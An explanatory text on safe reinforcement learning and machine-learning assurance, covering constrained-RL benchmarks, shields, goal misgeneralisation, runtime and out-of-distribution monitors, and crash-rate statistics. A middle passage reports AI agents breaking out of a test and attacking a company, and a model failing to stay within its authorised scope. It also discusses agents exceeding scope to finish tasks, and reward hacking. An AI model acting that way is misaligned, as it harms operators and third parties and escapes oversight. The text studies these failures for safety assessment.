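Meeting the limit also did not make training safe. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run that averaged exactly 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 would contain 250,000 unsafe steps. Those steps are harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable in a working warehouse. Ray and colleagues note that standard methods that do not store past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them.

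### Newer benchmarks

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) extended the suite with more robots, speed limits and camera input, and tested eight constrained methods at the same cost limit of 25. Some results were much better than in 2019. On one task, a simulated racing car trained by TRPO with a multiplier earned 1.19 times PPO's reward, and its cost was 0.77 times the limit, so safety doesn't always reduce reward. On another task, where a car has to press buttons, PPO's cost was 16 times the limit. Only two of the constrained methods met the limit there, and neither earned more than 1% of PPO's reward.

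The same method can also behave very differently in different software. *Safety-Gymnasium* reports that three implementations of TRPO with a multiplier had average costs of 2.38, 0.01 and 0.79 times the limit on a walking humanoid. An assessor therefore needs results for the trained policy itself, not just a statement that engineers "used a constrained method".

*GUARD* (2023) is a test suite that builds on Safety Gym and is designed to make it easier to add new algorithms and tasks. *CRAX* (2026), another suite, uses accelerated hardware to run constrained tasks much faster, which matters because training needs many trials.

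### What an average cost hides

Wagner and colleagues set the cost limit to zero and reported the share of episodes with no violations. Their method requires each update to reduce cost by only a fixed fraction, normally 75%, of the largest available reduction. This leaves some room to improve the reward and avoids CPO's separate recovery step.

On tasks where a car drives in circles and a hopping robot obeys a speed limit, the policies completed 99% and 100% of episodes without a violation while still earning a good reward. But on the four tasks that involve reaching goals or pushing boxes among many obstacles, none of the 11 methods tested completed more than 93% of episodes without a violation, and the safest method on each task earned a negative reward.

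Their results let us calculate how bad the violating episodes were. If the average cost over all episodes is C and a share q of episodes has no violation, the average cost of a violating episode is C / (1 − q).

| Method and task | Average cost | Episodes without a violation | Average cost of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and colleagues' method, point robot reaching goals | 18 | 68% | 56 |
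| TRPO with multiplier, car driving in circles | 18 | 81% | 95 |
| TRPO with multiplier, hopping robot | 2.1 | 60% | 5 |

All three would meet Safety Gym's limit of 25. The first two have the same average cost, but the second's bad episodes are fewer and worse, as with robot B in the earlier comparison.

The 60% in the last row is an average over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. That is about the spread you would see if three runs produced a policy that never broke the limit and two produced a policy that broke it in every episode. Perhaps none of the trained robots behaves like the average, so the engineers should report each run separately.

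A generous limit can also lead an agent to behave less safely, because it permits more violations. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit from 0 to 15, the other methods became much less safe on the easier tasks, with little gain in reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly fell. If the warehouse can tolerate 2 seconds of close contact per shift, engineers shouldn't raise the training limit to 5 just to make learning easier.

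For each policy, the assessor should ask for the number of deliveries, the share of shifts with any violation, the longest violation and the worst shift. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining their method with further safeguards when it is in use.

### Safety during training and on physical robots

A robot that learns in a real building needs to be safe from its first day. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* aims to keep the expected cost within a set limit in every training episode. The method learns a model of how the robot moves, then draws many versions that are plausible given the data. It runs a policy only if the policy meets the limit, with some margin, in every version. As data accumulate, the versions become more alike and the robot can try more productive behaviour.

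The proof assumes that the robot's true motion differs from the engineers' initial model by no more than a known amount, and that at least one policy is safe for every kind of motion in that range. If a heavy load makes the robot brake worse than the range allows, the guarantee no longer holds. The proof may also require a very large number of sampled models. The researchers found that far fewer worked in simulation and on real hardware, but the proof doesn't cover runs with fewer models, so the evidence for their safety comes from those tests.

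*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a method that starts with an existing cautious policy and returns control to it whenever further exploration might be unsafe. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the method is safe throughout learning, and it reports tests on hardware. For the warehouse, the cautious policy could be a simple program that stops whenever anyone is in the aisle.

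In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, violations stay within the permitted level throughout training if the first policy is safe, and decline to that level if it isn't. The researchers trained policies in simulation and ran them without further training on a humanoid robot and a small drone. The drone flew between waypoints without colliding.

A policy trained to respect constraints can still break them when transferred to a real robot. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, tested such a policy on a Unitree H1 humanoid. On its own, the policy broke 10.04 limits per second. Adding a filter that corrects the robot's commands to respect joint, torque and collision limits cut the rate by 92%, to 0.80 per second. On a robot arm, the filter eliminated violations.

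A rate of 0.80 violations per second is still 2,880 per hour. Many may be harmless, since both a collision and a joint that turns slightly too fast count as violations. But an assessor who saw only the 92% reduction could easily overlook how many were left.

### Shielding

A shield checks each action the policy proposes against a model of the environment, and replaces the action if, according to the model, it could lead to a violation. Because the safety argument depends on the shield, the policy can be arbitrarily complex.

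Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 1.5 m/s, brakes at 1.5 m/s² and chooses an action every 0.2 seconds. If the shield lets it continue towards a person, it travels 0.3 m before the next decision and needs another 0.75 m to stop. It therefore needs 1.55 m of clear space to stay at least 0.5 m from somebody standing still. If there is less, the shield makes it brake immediately, so the robot can always stop before it breaks the 0.5 m limit.

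This reasoning depends on an accurate model. If the model treats people as stationary, the shield will let the robot continue towards someone 1.55 m away who is walking towards it at 1 m/s. They will collide about 0.7 seconds later, while the robot is still moving at about 0.8 m/s. The robot needs 2.75 m to stop before that person comes within 0.5 m. A distance of 1.55 m is also too short if a wet floor halves the robot's braking or a sensor detects people late.

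*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows how much an agent's constraint violations can depend on the quality of its safety filter. On two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the researchers combined a learned policy with a filter that simulated what would happen next. The combination had no violations and earned at least as much reward as CPO and an unconstrained method. A filter that used a learned approximation instead reduced violations considerably but did not eliminate them.

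This is encouraging evidence that a shield need not reduce reward much. However, nobody can model warehouse workers as accurately as they can model a simulated robot. Engineers can build more caution into the model by assuming that anyone may walk towards the robot at any time, but the robot would then hardly move in a crowded aisle.

The assessor should test the assumptions in the shield's model by measuring stopping distances with full loads on the worst permitted floor and recording how fast people walk. It also helps to run the policy in simulation with the shield switched off. Any gap in the shield's model is dangerous if the policy would hit someone every hour without the shield, but the same gap matters much less if it would do so once in a thousand hours.

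### A racing drone on a changed track

An agent that does well on any of these tests under conditions like those of training may still violate its constraints under other conditions. Safety Gym's random layouts stop an agent from memorising one route, but its standard tasks draw training and test layouts from the same distribution.

A National Academies report describes a drone that learned to race by reinforcement learning and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outperformed it. The report attributes this to training that didn't generalise to the new course, and says researchers saw similar results in car-racing games.

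Beating a champion was strong evidence of the agent's skill, but only on one track. For the warehouse robot, the equivalent of a new track might be a moved shelf or a new one-way system. The engineers should repeat the safety tests after each such change, at low speed and with nobody in the aisle at first.

### CoinRun and the pursuit of the wrong goal

The drone lost much of its advantage in new conditions. In other experiments, agents stayed skilful but used their skill for something else.

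CoinRun is a video game with randomly generated levels, designed to test whether agents can cope with levels they haven't seen. The player starts on the left, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for collecting a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels in which the coin was always at the far right, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

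The reward was correct throughout. The intended goal and a simpler one, "go to the right", earned the same reward in every training level, as with the warehouse robot and the yellow floor.

A single success rate would not distinguish an agent that plays badly from one that plays well but fails at the intended task. Suppose an agent reaches the end of 95 out of 100 test levels but collects the coin in only 40. If the assessor records only the coins, the agent appears to have become bad at the game, even though reaching the end of 95 levels shows that it can still play well.

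Shah and colleagues found that the length of training can have a similar effect. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster. It can also collect shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After the monsters had gone, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on the full 200 steps. Training on episodes of 100 steps solved the problem, because the agent then had experience of the gridworld without monsters.

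The agent had created the new conditions itself by destroying the monsters. A warehouse robot could do something similar if it cleared the nearest shelves in the first hour and spent the rest of the shift in aisles it rarely saw in training. Tests should therefore last at least as long as a real shift.

### Separating lost competence from a wrong goal

Shah and colleagues changed one thing at a time to distinguish a loss of competence from pursuit of the wrong goal. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and had trained beside a bot that already knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided obstacles and followed the new bot, repeatedly losing points even though it could observe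 its own rewards.

An agent that does nothing or acts at random in that environment usually scores 0 or 1, so following the wrong bot was much worse than being incompetent. Assessors should also test a random or stationary agent, because a score below that baseline suggests that the agent being assessed is doing something systematic.

Constraints can also misgeneralise. Suppose the cost signal was correct, but every person in the warehouse robot's training wore an orange vest. To test for this, the assessor could run 100 passes in each of four conditions.

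| Condition | Kept 0.5 m from the person | Kept 0.5 m from the vest | Reached the station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a vest | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| Person without a vest | 31 | No vest present | 97 |
| Vest on a rack, no person | No person present | 98 | 97 |
| Person in a vest, dim light | 52 | 52 | 40 |

In the first three conditions, the robot almost always reaches the station. It keeps its distance from a vest whether or not anybody is wearing it, but often comes too close to a person without one, so it has learned to avoid vests rather than people. In dim light, it does badly at everything, which suggests that it has lost competence. The second condition alone would not distinguish between these two failures, because a robot that could no longer detect people at all would produce the same result.

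Goal misgeneralisation also requires that the agent still be capable of the intended task. Shah and colleagues provisionally count an agent as capable if it could learn the task in the new conditions much faster than from scratch. To test this, the engineers could briefly retrain the robot with people in ordinary clothes. If it soon keeps its distance from them, it already had most of the necessary skills. If it needs almost as much training as a new robot, it failed because it lacked those skills.

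The two faults need different repairs. The robot that avoids vests needs training with people in varied clothing, while the one that fails in dim light may need a better sensor or a rule that it works only when the lights are on. Neither robot should work near people in the conditions where it failed until the engineers fix the fault.

### A scope test that stopped a release

Language models can misgeneralise in the same way. Shah and colleagues gave a large model ten example dialogues in which it asked for two unknown values before working out a sum. When they gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

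Constraints matter more when such models act as agents, with access to files, websites and other software. An agent's authorised scope is the set of systems and actions its operators have permitted. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

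Reliability matters because an agent that stays within its scope in most tasks could have an excellent average score and still do serious damage in one of the others. Delaying the release until the agent reliably stays within its scope treats scope as a constraint, which good performance elsewhere can't offset.

An agent that fails a scope test might have lost track of its instructions during a long task, or it might have exceeded its scope because doing so helped it finish. To distinguish these causes, testers could compare tasks in which exceeding its scope helps the agent with equally long tasks in which it doesn't. If violations are equally common in both, confusion is the more likely cause. If they occur almost only when they help, clearer reminders of the instructions probably won't be enough, and the operators need access controls that the agent cannot bypass.

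## Detecting failures while the system is running

A runtime monitor is a component that watches a running system and raises an alarm or triggers a safe action. Engineers use monitors because tests before release can't cover every street or warehouse aisle. A robot's shield is one kind of monitor, since it replaces actions that could break a limit. Monitoring a pedestrian detector is harder because the correct answer isn't available while the van is driving, so the monitor has to rely on indirect signs that the detector may be wrong.

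### What a monitor can observe

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes European aviation guidance on monitoring a system's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. A monitor can also compare the output with data from another sensor, or with what is physically possible.

| What the monitor checks | Reason for an alarm on the van | Failure it can miss |
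|---|---|---|
| Input | The frame is too dark, or the van has left its approved area | A missed pedestrian in good light |
| Confidence | The detector's score is close to 0.5 | A confident miss |
| Internal activations | They differ from those of the training frames | A person whose activations resemble those of an empty road |
| A second sensor | Radar finds an object where the detector finds nothing | A person whom heavy rain hides from both sensors |
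| Consistency over time | A pedestrian vanishes between two frames | A person the detector never found |

Consistency checks need very little theory. At 20 frames per second, someone walking at 1.5 m/s moves only 7.5 cm between frames. If the detector finds a person in five frames but not in the sixth, and nothing has moved in front of them, the sixth result is probably wrong. The monitor can briefly keep the last known position so that the van continues to brake.

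Engineers can estimate how much simple input checks help. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a system approved only for Germany. If half of all use outside the approved conditions happens abroad, and the vehicle detects 99% of the cases abroad, the check catches 49.5% of all use outside the approved conditions. For more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs, however, engineers can measure the false-alarm rate but not the absolute detection rate, because nobody has a representative sample of everything unfamiliar.

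An input check can also fail for the same reasons as the system it protects. The National Academies point out that if a car uses computer vision to check for fog, errors in the vision component become errors in the check.

### Confidence and distance in feature space

The simplest monitor of confidence uses the maximum softmax probability. A classifier's last layer produces a number zₖ, called a logit, for each class k, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

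pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The monitor raises an alarm if the largest probability is below a threshold. Suppose a classifier chooses between "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "neither". For one image, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a largest probability of 0.94. For another, logits of 1.2, 1 and 0.8 give 0.40, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag only the second image. The method relies on the largest probability being lower when the model is wrong. If the van's detector gives a score of 0.002 to a frame that shows a person in a carnival costume, the largest probability is 0.998, so the monitor raises no alarm.

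Other monitors use the network's features, the numbers it calculates just before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new image's features x lie from the average features μ of a class, allowing for how much each feature normally varies:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary, individually and together. The monitor calculates D² for every class and raises an alarm if even the smallest value is above a threshold.

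Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A frame that differs from the average by 4 on the first feature and 10 on the second has a D² of 16 + 1 = 17. A frame that differs by 1 and 20 has a D² of 1 + 4 = 5. The first frame is more unusual, even though the second is further from the average in a straight line.

The Mahalanobis method works best if the classes form roughly elliptical clouds of similar shape. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) describe two alternatives with weaker assumptions in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. A nearest-neighbour monitor measures the distance between a new image's features and the closest ones from the training images, but it has to store and search the training features. A bounding-box monitor divides the training images into clusters and records the lowest and highest value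 of each feature in each cluster. The paper's version counts how many features of a new image fall outside these ranges, and uses the count for the best-fitting cluster.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction converts a model's scores into a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The engineers take n labelled frames that they did not use in training. For each frame, they calculate a strangeness value, such as 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to the correct label. They sort the values from lowest to highest and let q be the value at position

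⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new frame, the set includes every label whose strangeness would be at most q.

With 999 frames and an α of 1%, q is the 990th value. Suppose q is 0.97, so the set includes any label with a probability of at least 0.03. If the detector gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2, the set contains both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and the van can slow down. If it gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.01, the set contains only "no pedestrian".

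The set contains the correct label with at least 99% probability, however poor the detector is. This guarantee requires the 999 frames and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 frames is equally likely. The new frame's strangeness is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has at least a 99% chance of being no higher than q. The frames are not exchangeable if the engineers collect the 999 frames in summer and the van drives in winter. Exchangeability also fails if the 999 frames come from a few continuous recordings, because neighbouring frames resemble each other.

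Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average over all frames. If only 1% of frames contain a pedestrian, a monitor that always leaves "pedestrian" out of the set can still be right 99% of the time. The engineers should therefore calibrate on pedestrians alone, using one frame from each encounter. To reach an error rate of 0.1%, they need at least 999 encounters. With exactly 999, q is the highest strangeness among them.

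### Results on OpenOOD and a newer benchmark

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. OpenOOD is a public benchmark for methods that detect OOD images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about 40 methods on image classifiers. The table shows how well four of them separated OOD images from familiar ones, measured by AUC, where guessing would score 0.5. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10 has ten categories of very small images. Images in the "near" sets are harder to distinguish from familiar images than those in the "far" sets.

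| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.880 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.554 | 0.743 | 0.842 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.711 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| ASH (simplifies activations before scoring) | 0.782 | 0.957 | 0.753 |

None of the four methods performed best on every dataset. ASH was the best on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, so an engineer can't simply pick the top method from a published ranking.

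*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) still uses OpenOOD and adds two newer benchmarks. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues report more recent results for ImageNet in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026). They tested 21 methods on EVA02-L, a much stronger network, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. OpenOOD's near group for ImageNet consists of two sets, NINCO and SSB-hard. The best method on each set wrongly accepted 16.9% of the images in NINCO and 33.1% of those in SSB-hard.

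They also built a harder set from 655 images in ImageNet. The original annotators had given each one a label from the 1,000 categories, but it showed something else, such as a tropical fish labelled as an electric ray. On this set, the best method wrongly accepted 65.0% of the images. A variant of the Mahalanobis distance, which was the weakest of the four methods in the table on ImageNet, came first on both NINCO and the new set.

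These results slightly overstate performance, because the researchers chose the best of 21 methods after seeing how each performed on the set being tested. The new set is also unusually difficult, since people had already mistaken every image in it for a familiar category. An assessor should expect a monitor to catch obviously strange scenes much more reliably than it catches a mannequin or an unfamiliar type of mobility scooter.

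### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this kind of benchmark measures the wrong thing. In their view, safety depends on whether the output is wrong, and a network can be right about an unfamiliar input or wrong about a familiar one. They call an input "out of model scope" if the network gets it wrong.

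In one example, a network correctly classified 93.7% of ordinary test images and 80.4% of moderately brightened ones. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

To measure the effect on safety, researchers simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, which they could do because they knew where each image came from. They tested it with two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Where the images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It missed a larger share where the researchers had altered familiar images, for example by blurring them. These shares depend on how many unfamiliar images a test includes. If unfamiliar scenes are rarer on the road than in the tests, a larger share of the errors will come from familiar scenes, and the detector will miss a larger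 share of errors overall.

The van's detector missed 8 of 10,000 test encounters. If those encounters came from the same recordings as the training frames, even a system that perfectly identified unfamiliar inputs would have flagged none of the eight misses.

Later work has adopted the distinction, including *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). The best defence of the older benchmarks is that engineers can count errors only on inputs they have collected and labelled, and the most worrying inputs are those nobody has thought to collect. Sets of strange images are a crude substitute for those missing inputs. This is a good reason to keep such images in the test, and Guérin and colleagues recommend doing so, but the monitor's score should still depend on how many wrong outputs it catches.

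A bounding-box monitor usually learns what is normal from all the training images, including those the network gets wrong. Excluding those images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were correct.

### Whether common detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, accept the goal of finding unfamiliar inputs but argue that the usual methods can't achieve it. Confidence scores measure whether the model is unsure which known label to choose, and feature distances measure whether the features are unusual, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

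A classifier may fail to detect unfamiliar inputs because it learns only the features that separate its own classes. In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of only 0.537. Confidence scores can also make the opposite error and flag familiar images as new. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, which lowers the network's confidence in any one label.

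Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies:

- Training the network to be unsure about a collection of strange images improved detection on most test sets, but lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for objects similar to the examples in that class. A network that had seen cups and skyscrapers as "anything else" recognised bottles as unfamiliar, but not hamsters.
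- Measuring the model's uncertainty about its own parameters became less useful with more training data, because that uncertainty shrinks even though unfamiliar objects still exist.
- Larger networks did better, but even the largest they tested had features that left some familiar and unfamiliar images indistinguishable.

The argument explains convincingly why no monitor of this kind can be complete, but it is weaker if the purpose is to catch errors. Suppose a parked car half hides a pedestrian on an ordinary street, and the detector's score is 0.4. Li and colleagues would count an alarm as a mistake because the scene is familiar. By Guérin and colleagues' standard, the alarm is useful if the detector is wrong, and errors are more likely on ambiguous images. Under both standards, it is still a problem when the detector misses a pedestrian with high confidence.

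Rozumnyi and colleagues' experiments also suggest that models sometimes have the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. They tested eight models that match images to written labels, and added labels for things outside the 1,000 categories. When the added labels were look-alikes suggested by a language model, the models wrongly accepted 58.6% of the new set on average, compared with 77.8% for the best methods without extra labels. When the added labels were the true labels of the test images, the figure fell to 13.8%. The models could therefore distinguish most of the images when given the right labels. This supports Li and colleagues' view that a detector needs some information about what to expect, and the hazard analysis is a sensible source of it.

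### False alarms and delay

At 20 frames per second, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of frames raises 72 false alarms an hour. The published results above use a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar images, which would mean one false alarm a second. At a threshold that keeps false alarms rare enough for driving, the monitor would miss even more unfamiliar images than those results indicate.

A van that averages 50 km/h takes 20,000 hours to cover a million km. At 72 false alarms an hour, the monitor would raise 1.44 million over that distance, while the fleet's engineers were deciding whether to accept one ghost-braking event or five. The monitor therefore can't trigger hard braking every time it flags a frame.

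The engineers could require ten flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm. This would remove isolated false alarms, though not those caused by an odd shadow that stays in view. It would also delay a real alarm by about half a second. A van at 50 km/h travels 7 m in that time, so its stopping distance would rise from 18 m to 25 m. If a pedestrian stepped out 18 m ahead, the van would hit them at about 35 km/h instead of stopping just in time.

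False alarms are less disruptive when the response is milder. The National Academies suggest that a vehicle that can't identify a distant object should slow down and get closer, which may allow it to recognise the object. The van could slow gently after two or three flagged frames and brake hard only if radar also detected something in its path. Even so, slowing dozens of times an hour would annoy its driver and the drivers behind, so the threshold would still need to be much stricter than 0.1%.

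### The driver as the last safeguard

The target for the van's detector is based on the assumption that the driver catches 90% of its misses. This is doubtful because people tend to check a reliable system less and less, which is called automation complacency. If the van has to brake for a pedestrian once per 10,000 km and the detector misses 0.1% of these pedestrians, it misses one per 10 million km. Somebody who drives 40,000 km a year would see the van brake correctly about four times a year and fail about once in 250 years, so nothing in their experience would suggest that they still need to watch for pedestrians.

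False alarms make this worse. A driver who hears 72 warnings an hour, all of them wrong, will probably ignore the next one too.

A warning or handover can also come too late to count as a safeguard. In 2022, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit stationary emergency or roadworks vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. At 50 km/h, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to look up and brake travels 21 m before the vehicle begins to slow. The late handovers may not have caused the crashes, because the drivers were supposed to be watching throughout.

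An assessor should ask the engineers to measure the 90% figure. They could stage misses on a closed track with dummies, using drivers who have worked with the system for several months. New drivers who know they are in a trial would give a much better result than the fleet is likely to see.

### Monitoring for drift

Some problems develop too slowly for a frame-by-frame monitor to detect. Streets change, cameras age, and people start using new kinds of scooter. Drift monitoring compares recent data from the whole fleet with data from an earlier period.

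Misses are too rare for weekly counts to be useful, but the engineers can count the encounters that left less than 0.2 seconds to spare. If the fleet normally has 100 of these a week and they occur independently, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about 10. A count of 112 would be unremarkable, but 140 would warrant an investigation. The engineers should compare each week with the same season of the previous year so that they don't mistake a normal winter increase for a fault.

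This count misses people the detector never found, so someone also needs to label a random sample of recent frames. The labels also help to check whether a change in the input is causing errors. New street lamps may change every night-time frame without causing any errors, but a fashion for long dark coats could cause errors while barely changing the average frame.

When engineers find drift, they may retrain the detector. They then have to refit and retest its monitor because, as Guérin and colleagues note, a different network makes different errors. The old network's activation ranges may not apply to the new one.

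### Why monitors seldom reveal a misspecified goal

Every monitor described above would report normal operation for the warehouse robot that earns reward by lifting boxes off a scale and putting them back, because the robot is doing what its training rewarded. It has done this thousands of times in training, so the input is familiar and its activations are within their usual ranges. It chooses the action with a probability of 0.99. Its camera and laser scanner give the same position for the box, and the box moves as expected.

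Checking a system's outputs for errors doesn't help if the standard for a correct output contains the same mistake. Suppose a hospital wants to find untreated collapsed lungs, but the labels also count treated ones. A monitor trained on those labels would count it as a success when the system flags a patient who is already being treated with a chest drain.

An alarm that detects unfamiliar conditions may respond to some cases of goal misgeneralisation, since this failure appears in new conditions. For example, a robot that stacks boxes on the yellow floor by a fire exit may set off the alarm because the site is unfamiliar. But the alarm would not indicate that the robot has the wrong destination, and it might sound just as often at a new site where the robot works perfectly.

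A monitor can reveal a misspecified goal only if it measures something the training objective left out. Detectors of reward hacking use outside knowledge for this, such as a policy that people have already checked. A simpler example is a separate laser scanner that records how close a delivery robot comes to people. If the robot's reward counted only deliveries and it had learned to squeeze past workers three times an hour, those close passes would appear in the scanner's log on the first day.

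## Estimating how often harm will occur

A limit of 0.1% on missed pedestrians applies to every encounter the delivery vans will have, but engineers can test only a sample. They need to estimate how far the true miss rate could exceed the measured one, and how many injuries such a rate would cause.

### The rule of three

Suppose a detector misses a fraction m of pedestrians. If encounters are independent, the probability that it gets through n of them without a miss is

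(1 − m)ⁿ

If a detector's miss rate is 0.1%, the probability that it has no misses in 3,000 encounters is about 5%. So if engineers see no misses in 3,000 encounters, either the miss rate is below 0.1% or they have seen a result that had at most a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call 0.1% the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate. When a rare failure has not occurred in n encounters, this bound is about 3/n, which is why the approximation is called the rule of three.

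At one encounter per 10,000 km, 3,000 encounters take 30 million km of driving. A fleet of 500 vans that each drive 40,000 km a year would need 18 months to drive that far.

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that the detector meets the target. A detector exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time. But the test also rejects many good detectors. One with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would complete 3,000 encounters without a miss only 22% of the time. To reject fewer good detectors, the engineers can run a longer test that allows some misses.

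| Misses | Encounters needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30 million km |
| 1 | 4,740 | 47 million km |
| 4 | 9,150 | 92 million km |
| 8 | 14,430 | 144 million km |

The detector with a true rate of 0.05% would pass the longest of these tests about 70% of the time.

The vans' own detector missed 8 of 10,000 test encounters. That rate, 0.08%, is under the target, but the upper bound is 0.14%, because a detector with a true miss rate of 0.14% would still miss eight or fewer encounters in about 5% of such tests. The result doesn't show that the detector meets the target, even if the test had the right mix of day and night. To show that with 10,000 encounters, the detector could have missed at most four.

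The engineers must also fix the length of the test in advance and count every attempt. Suppose they retrain the detector after each failure and run a new test of 3,000 encounters. If 14 successive versions are all exactly at the limit, there is about an even chance that at least one passes.

### From misses to collisions

Under the assumptions behind the 0.1% target, a miss rate of 0.08% means 0.8 serious collisions per 100 million km, below the limit of one. At the upper bound of 0.14%, the fleet would have 1.4.

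This bound accounts only for sampling error in the encounters. If the driver catches half of the misses instead of 90%, the figure rises from 1.4 to about 7, and further tests of the detector would not reveal the mistake in the assumed catch rate, however many were run.

The engineers could avoid the assumption about the driver by counting serious collisions directly. By the rule of three, the fleet would have to drive 300 million km without one, which would take 15 years. Counting misses takes a tenth of the distance only because the engineers assume that drivers catch nine misses in ten.

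### How far automated vehicles would have to drive

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock found that automated vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Even under aggressive assumptions, the fleets of the time would have taken tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far. They concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety.

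The lower end of that range follows from the rule of three. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article about the study, gives the human death rate as 1.09 per 100 million miles and the required death-free distance as 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

To estimate a self-driving vehicle's death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, researchers need to observe about 96 deaths. If the vehicle has the same death rate as human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles of driving. Showing that it is slightly safer than human drivers takes even more miles, because the difference between two similar rates is small compared with the chance variation in each.

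It takes fewer miles of driving to estimate the rate of more common events. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes rather than deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still prevent many crashes from killing anyone. By his reading of RAND's graph, about 1 million miles would be enough.

The suggestion works less well for the vans. Pedestrians have no seat belts or airbags. Most crashes are minor, so a fleet could have fewer crashes overall than human drivers do and still hit more pedestrians.

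### The crash record of Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now driven far enough to test some of these claims. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It sorts crashes into 11 types and compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers, which are calculated from police reports and state mileage records.

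Using the same methods, Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table compares its crashes with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |
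| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Injury crash between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Injury crash between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 |
| Head-on crash in which an airbag inflates | 13 | 9 |

The reductions in injuries are far too large to be due to chance. The evidence on head-on crashes is inconclusive, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers could easily have nine when 13 are expected.

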